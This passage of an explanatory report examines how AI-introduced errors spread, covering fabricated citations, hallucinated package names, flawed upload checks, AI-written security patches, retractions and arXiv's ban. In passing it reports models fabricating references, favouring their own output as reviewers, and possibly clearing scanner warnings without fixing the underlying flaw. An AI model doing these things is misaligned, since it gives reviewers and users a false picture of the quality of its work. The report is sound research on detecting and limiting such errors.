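The real cases were hard to detect because most combined details from genuine publications. One cited the well-known paper Self-Refine with its correct preprint number, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Looking up the number would seem to confirm the reference. A person still had to check the results of even the improved software. Of the 49 references that its first pass marked as not found or as having another work's identifier, only five were fabricated. The other eight fabrications were among the partial matches because their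 titles resembled real ones.

False alarms are especially damaging when errors are rare. If 0.14% of references are fabricated and a checker wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, then among 10,000 references it will flag about 100 genuine works and at most 14 fabrications. An editor who trusted those results could accuse many honest authors.

The 0.14% is much better supported than the 17%, because İlter traced the original flags back to the papers, but it isn't a precise estimate for other literature. No second person independently checked the judgments, and 280 of the 326 rested on records already found and general knowledge, without a separate search. Eleven of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, so another sample of 50 could easily give a very different rate. The software also accepted a closely matching title without comparing the authors, so it would miss a reference with a real title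 and invented authors. The result therefore doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' estimate that, in August 2025, 0.39% of references in arXiv papers were fabricated.

İlter suggests that these mixtures of real and invented details could help researchers trace copying. If a later paper cited Self-Refine with the same invented authors and altered title, the entry would probably have been copied. But some invented co-authors appeared in more than one reference in İlter's sample, so researchers would first have to check whether a language model tends to produce those names by itself.

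## Stopping errors before and after they spread

Suppose that N errors enter software or the literature, and that each flawed work passes its error on to R others on average. If R is below one, the number of works affected in the long run is

total = N / (1 − R)

where R = m × s, as before. A check at the moment of writing lowers N. A check at each reuse lowers s, the share of reuses in which the error passes unnoticed. Earlier discovery lowers m, the number of reuses per flawed work. Repair removes errors from works that already have them.

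The best place to stop errors depends on how easily they spread. The table shows the total number of works affected by 1,000 initial errors.

| | R = 0.9 | R = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 10,000 | 1,053 |
| Half as many errors enter | 5,000 | 526 |
| Half as many pass each reuse | 1,818 | 1,026 |

Misprinted citations had a spread number of about 0.77, so better checking by people who reuse references would have prevented a large share of them. The rough figure for repeated invalid titles at computer science conferences was only 0.05. Errors like those rarely spread, and common-cause errors don't spread at all, so nearly all the benefit comes from keeping both kinds from being introduced.

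### Checking names and references

The simplest entry check is to look up a package name in the registry before using it. This would have exposed `react-codeshift` at any time before Eriksen registered it. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, people had registered 25 by November 2026, so a lookup would have caught about 99% but missed the registered names, which are the dangerous ones. A stricter check could also reject packages that are very new or have few users, but it would block some legitimate packages.

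Software can look up references in the same way. Tay tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit, and found that these tools almost never invent a work. They retrieve real papers and use ordinary code, not the language model, to verify each citation. They still got some details wrong because of errors in the index, and cited some real papers for claims those papers did not support.

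Newer models also make fewer of these errors, even without checks. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations, though some other recent models still did. Invented package names had become less common but had not disappeared. The literature will improve more slowly than the models because some authors use older or weaker models and papers take months to appear.

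### Tests and proofs

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the right answer. The faulty upload check passed all its tests because none of them included a folder like `/uploads-private`. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, it can leave the same case out of both.

A mathematical proof covers every possible input, but it shows only that the code meets its specification. If the specification is "accept a path only if it begins with `/uploads`", the faulty line meets it and would be proved correct. To expose the flaw, the specification would have to require that the file be inside the folder. Someone still has to think of that requirement, but only once, and the computer can then check every later version of the function against it.

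### Human review under growing volume

Reviewers rarely look for fabricated references. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, but the answers are plausible because thorough checking takes so long. Sixteen people needed about a month to examine the 2,530 references that the researchers' software had flagged, or roughly 158 each.

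Automatic screening makes checking references manageable. The software flagged 2,530 references in 56,381 papers, so a conference using it would have had to examine about one reference for every 22 papers. However, such a selective filter may miss many fabrications. A looser one would catch more but also flag more genuine works, and even with the selective filter, 71% of the flagged references were not clearly invalid.

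The number of papers is also growing faster than the number of people who can read them. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026 (Gault, 2026). Volunteers moderate these papers, and arXiv says a fairly small group of authors takes up much of their time with poor work, which can delay other papers for days or weeks.

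In October 2026, arXiv limited each author to two submissions per calendar month and three under consideration at once. It still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the limit, and the total might have risen further without it. But a limit per author can do little to slow growth from more people submitting one or two papers each.

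A second language model can review far more than people can, but this helps only if it doesn't miss the same errors as the first. Models also tend to prefer their own output, which is a drawback when they judge their own work. Queen and Zou tested 50 published findings about language models and found that 22 were largely no longer true, but that this preference had become stronger.

### Waiting before installing a new release

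A developer can also let others try a new release first. Pinning a version does this indefinitely, but it also keeps out corrections. As a compromise, some installers, including pnpm (an alternative to npm), can ignore any release younger than a chosen age. With a seven-day waiting period, the clinic's installer would skip `uploads` 3.2.0 for its first week and install the previous version.

This helps only if somebody else finds the fault during that week. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, and discovery takes T days on average, the share of faults that come to light during a wait of w days is

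share found = 1 − e^(−w/T)

If malware took an average of one day to discover (an invented figure), a seven-day wait would avoid 99.9% of cases. Quiet mistakes take far longer to discover. If the average were 1,800 days, roughly the average time Robinson and colleagues found between the first vulnerable version of an npm package and its fix, the same wait would avoid 0.4%. Discovery must come somewhat before the fix, but even if it took only a year on average, the wait would avoid just 2%.

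Malware is found quickly partly because security companies look for it. Their scanners can search every new npm release for suspicious behavior, such as sending passwords to an unknown server, even if no ordinary user installs the package. A faulty path check looks like normal code, so it is often found only when somebody uses the program and notices a problem. If every user waits a week to install a new release, that may happen a week later.

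Waiting periods do little to stop most flaws that AI systems write, but they defend well against attackers who exploit package names that those systems invent. If someone registered such a name and published malware under it, the installer would block the package for the first week. Starting with a harmless release would gain the attacker little, because the malicious update would have its own waiting period.

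Waiting before installing new releases delays fixes. For npm, the typical fix appears 19 days before the public warning, so an installer that waits seven days would still accept it 12 days before the warning. When the warning comes first, or attackers are already using the flaw, the developer needs to make an exception to the wait.

### Withdrawing a release and sending updates

Once the maintainer of `uploads` discovers the flaw, they can prevent new installations most quickly by withdrawing version 3.2.0. Registries restrict withdrawals because other programs may need that exact version. In 2016, a developer removed an 11-line package called left-pad from npm, and many programs that depended on it could no longer be installed. npm now generally allows removal only within 72 hours of publication or when few people use the package. Otherwise, maintainers can attach a warning. PyPI lets them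 "yank" a release, so installers skip it unless a program requires exactly that version.

Withdrawing a release lowers m by preventing future reuse. It doesn't help the clinic if the release is already on its server, and it doesn't affect pasted copies or the security handbook.

Automated update requests address the first of these problems. A program such as GitHub's Dependabot compares a project's dependencies with published warnings and opens a pull request that changes the version number. The project's tests run on the change, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. If three projects that must update in turn each accepted an automatic request within a week, a correction would pass through all of them within 21 days, compared with about 258 days at the median delay that Hasan and colleagues found.

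However, maintainers have some reason to ignore these requests, because many programs that contain a flawed package never run the flawed code. Requests limited to flawed code that the program can run would be easier to take seriously, though they would leave out some real dangers.

Automatic updates can't reach pasted code, so somebody has to contact its owner. In the studies of copied flaws, only about one in ten owners accepted a public patch, so most flawed copies remain available to the next programmer or coding agent. Notifying owners is still worth the modest effort for heavily used projects, where one repair protects many people.

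### Repairs written by AI

AI systems can write patches much faster than people, which could help when copies of the same code have changed too much for one standard patch to fix them all. But a repair could also add a new flaw.

In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) measured both effects in a laboratory. Four Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 tasks that invite security mistakes. A language model then reviewed each program for flaws, and the model that wrote it rewrote it using the reviewer's comments and general security advice. Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, counted possible weaknesses before and after the rewrite. In a second version, the writing model also received the scanners' findings on the original program.

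With the reviewer's comments, the average number of findings per program fell 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78. It fell 57% when the model also received the scanners' findings. But depending on the model and version, 15% to 22% of the rewrites contained at least one type of weakness that was absent before. Across all the programs, rewrites in the first version of the experiment added roughly one new finding for every three they removed, and those in the second added one for nearly every four.

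The code that was best to begin with improved least after review. Claude Opus 4.8's first drafts had an average of 0.82 findings per program. Rewriting them in response to the reviewer's comments reduced this only to 0.75, because it removed about 0.33 findings per program but added about 0.26. As AI-written code improves, asking a model to rewrite everything could therefore do as much harm as good. A better policy would be to change only code with a confirmed flaw and scan the result again.

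The second version probably exaggerates the benefit, because the model received findings from the same scanners used to evaluate its work. It could eliminate a scanner's warning without removing the underlying danger. Surikov also measured only scanner findings, not whether each repaired program still worked.

The evidence from open-source projects is less direct. The AI-authored commits in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* introduced more security issues than they fixed, but most of those commits were presumably ordinary work rather than repairs. Neither study shows how often an AI-written security patch damages a real project. As with any other flaw, the damage from a bad patch would depend mostly on how many programs load the package.

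### Retraction and the RetractoBot trial

Authors often go on citing a paper long after its retraction, as Gracia found. Many retractions also come too late to prevent much of an error's spread. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a study of 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23, issued expressions of concern about 38, and attached other notices to 41. The notices had little or no visible effect on citation rates. They appeared an average of five years after publication, while citations peaked after about four to five and a half years whether or not a paper had a notice. The pattern could differ for other authors, although these papers appeared in 65 journals.

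A direct message might work better than a notice. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested this in a trial called RetractoBot, reported in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*. They randomly divided 15,921 retracted articles into two groups. In January and February 2024, they sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited articles in the first group, about 31 per article, and sent none about the second group. They waited three months to allow for papers already in press, then counted new citations for a year.

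The emails made no detectable difference to the citation rate, which was 0.007 lower in the group with emails (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041). The true effect could be a small fall or a small rise. Yet of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions.

The most likely explanation is that the emails went to authors who had already cited an article, whereas most new citations probably come from authors who have never cited it. Those authors need a warning while they are preparing their reference lists. Some reference managers, the programs many authors use to store and format citations, now give one, and DeVito and colleagues suggest that this may already have reduced citations in both groups. That could also have made an effect of the emails harder to detect.

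The trial measured new citations to the retracted article, not whether authors corrected their own papers, so it doesn't rule out other uses for alerts. An alert to someone who has already cited an error can't lower m at the source, but it could lead that person to correct their own paper.

Anyone who finds a fabricated reference can also alert the researcher whose name is on it. In March 2026, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* contacted scholars, including Sarah Richardson, about citations to works they had never written, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). These scholars can recognize the fabrication immediately if it turns up again.

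### How publishers correct fabricated references

When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had acted on almost none of the flagged papers. Publishers are now paying more attention, but they don't agree on what to do. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with doubtful references to their authors and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). PLOS said it was considering ways to screen all its submissions.

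Experts also disagree about whether to retract published papers that contain fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of leading medical journals, argue for retracting all of them. They write that authors accept responsibility for the whole text and that retractions might make others check more carefully. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on whether the reference supports the paper's results. Topaz agrees. Of the papers his team flagged, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, many of them probably honest mistakes by people who had not checked an AI tool's output.

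A graded response makes more sense if the aim is to stop errors from spreading. Retracting a sound study because of one incidental fabricated reference removes good evidence along with the error, and an author who expects a retraction has less reason to report a mistake. A correction removes the false entry and leaves the rest. But a few fabricated references can be a sign that the authors did not read the literature they describe, and an editor can't tell whether they did from the reference list alone.

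Replacing invented references with real ones may not fix an article. Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian, found that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery and mental health did not exist. The author told Retraction Watch that she had submitted the wrong draft and supplied a new list of 21 references, but the website could verify only four. A third list contained 25 real works. The author said that all the article's claims remained unchanged. If the journal accepted that list, the article would pass any automatic check that its references exist, but nobody would know whether the new sources supported sentences written before they were chosen. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics at Northwestern University, considers inaccurate citations of real works a bigger problem than invented ones because they are much harder to detect.

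Corrections can be slow even when the fault is plain. In November 2025, a pharmaceutical journal published by Springer Nature printed an article with five references that did not appear to exist, one of them credited to a cofounder of Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the journal had still not updated the article a year later. Journals can act sooner by publishing an expression of concern. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* explains that the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, recommends this when resolving a credible complaint will take several months.

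Some journals have acted faster. *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault?"; 李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the aging brain that *PNAS* retracted in July 2026, nine months after publication. The commentary's authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references. Most of the dozen or more references it produced could not be found in public databases. Ordinary software could have looked up the identifiers, so the task didn't need a language model.

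Topaz and colleagues want publishers to screen references before peer review and to search their existing articles for fabrications. They also want research databases to attach warnings to flagged papers and integrity databases to add a category for fabricated references, according to the University of Eastern Finland. The warnings would probably limit copying the most, since authors could see them when about to copy from a flagged paper. A false warning would reach just as many authors, so the warnings would have to be accurate.

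### Sanctions for fabricated references

arXiv has the clearest penalty. In May 2026, it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, gave fabricated references as an example, along with leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make further changes. An author who leaves such things in has shown that "we can't trust anything in the paper", he wrote, as quoted by 404 Media.

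arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that a detection program identifies papers that may break the rule and that readers can report others. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year. In some cases, arXiv will then accept only work that has passed peer review elsewhere, typically until the author has submitted three such papers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, unless somebody added their names without permission. For a collaboration of thousands, it relies on the group to identify and discipline the person who posted the paper.

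Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at such a scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv papers contained about 3,350 fabricated references in August 2025 alone. Sigurðsson says that tools for detecting AI output soon become outdated as models change and authors adapt. This is less of a problem for detecting fabricated references than for detecting AI style, because whether a cited work exists doesn't depend on which model suggested it.

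Conferences and universities have their own rules. Xu and colleagues note that the chairs of ICLR, a leading AI conference, issued guidelines for 2026 that warn against fabricated citations. 李 and 梅 describe a paper on fertility in Hong Kong that a journal retracted in December 2025. Its senior author then gave up his post as associate dean, and the University of Hong Kong said that the first author, a doctoral student, would face its disciplinary procedure.

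### Legal duties for software

Software makers have had a legal duty to report some flaws since the autumn. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, set 11 September 2026 as the start of its reporting rules for manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include most commercial software sold in the EU. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must:

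- send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours;
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

It must also inform affected users. The duty is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the flaw.

These deadlines don't apply to a flaw that nobody has exploited. If the company that sells the clinic its booking program found the faulty upload check before any attacker did, it would not have to report the flaw under this rule. Most AI-introduced flaws will probably go unexploited for most of their existence.

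A second duty under the act, which applies from 11 December 2027, could do more to limit spread. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, must tell whoever maintains it and share the code for any fix it has written. The company would therefore have to tell the maintainer of `uploads`, whose correction could reach every other program that loads the package. This shortens the time before the error is discovered at the source, which lowers m. The act does not cover volunteers who publish open-source code without a commercial purpose, and it does not require anyone to search for pasted copies.

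### Who should bear the responsibility

Penalties such as arXiv's fall on individual authors, although a fabricated reference reaches print only after reviewers, editors and publishers have all missed it. A publisher that never checked the references loses little. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, points to the pressure on researchers to publish quickly and collect citations. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references were especially common in papers by small teams and people early in their careers, for whom a year's ban could be far more damaging than for an established professor.

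One reply is that authors can prevent the error with the least effort, because they know which works they have read, while a reviewer has to investigate every unfamiliar title. A publisher's check also cannot catch every error, and authors who rely on it may become less careful. Without a penalty, someone producing dozens of papers with a language model has little reason to spend an hour checking the references.

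Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different cases. A penalty can deter people who know they are taking a risk, but it does little about those who believe a reference is real. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 86.7% of researchers who used AI tools said they always verified the references these tools gave them, although 41.5% of all respondents pasted reference entries without checking. An automatic check at submission would most help people who don't realize a reference is false. The journal or preprint server could send the author a list of references it could not find and ask for a link, a copy or a correction.

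If a platform checks for invented references before it considers a ban, an honest author can correct a mistake before anyone copies it, and a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve instead of leading to a year's ban. An author who then resubmits the same references has much less of an excuse. A platform that bans authors without first offering such a check leaves them to do work that it could largely automate, and it will find many errors only after publication, when other people may already have used them.
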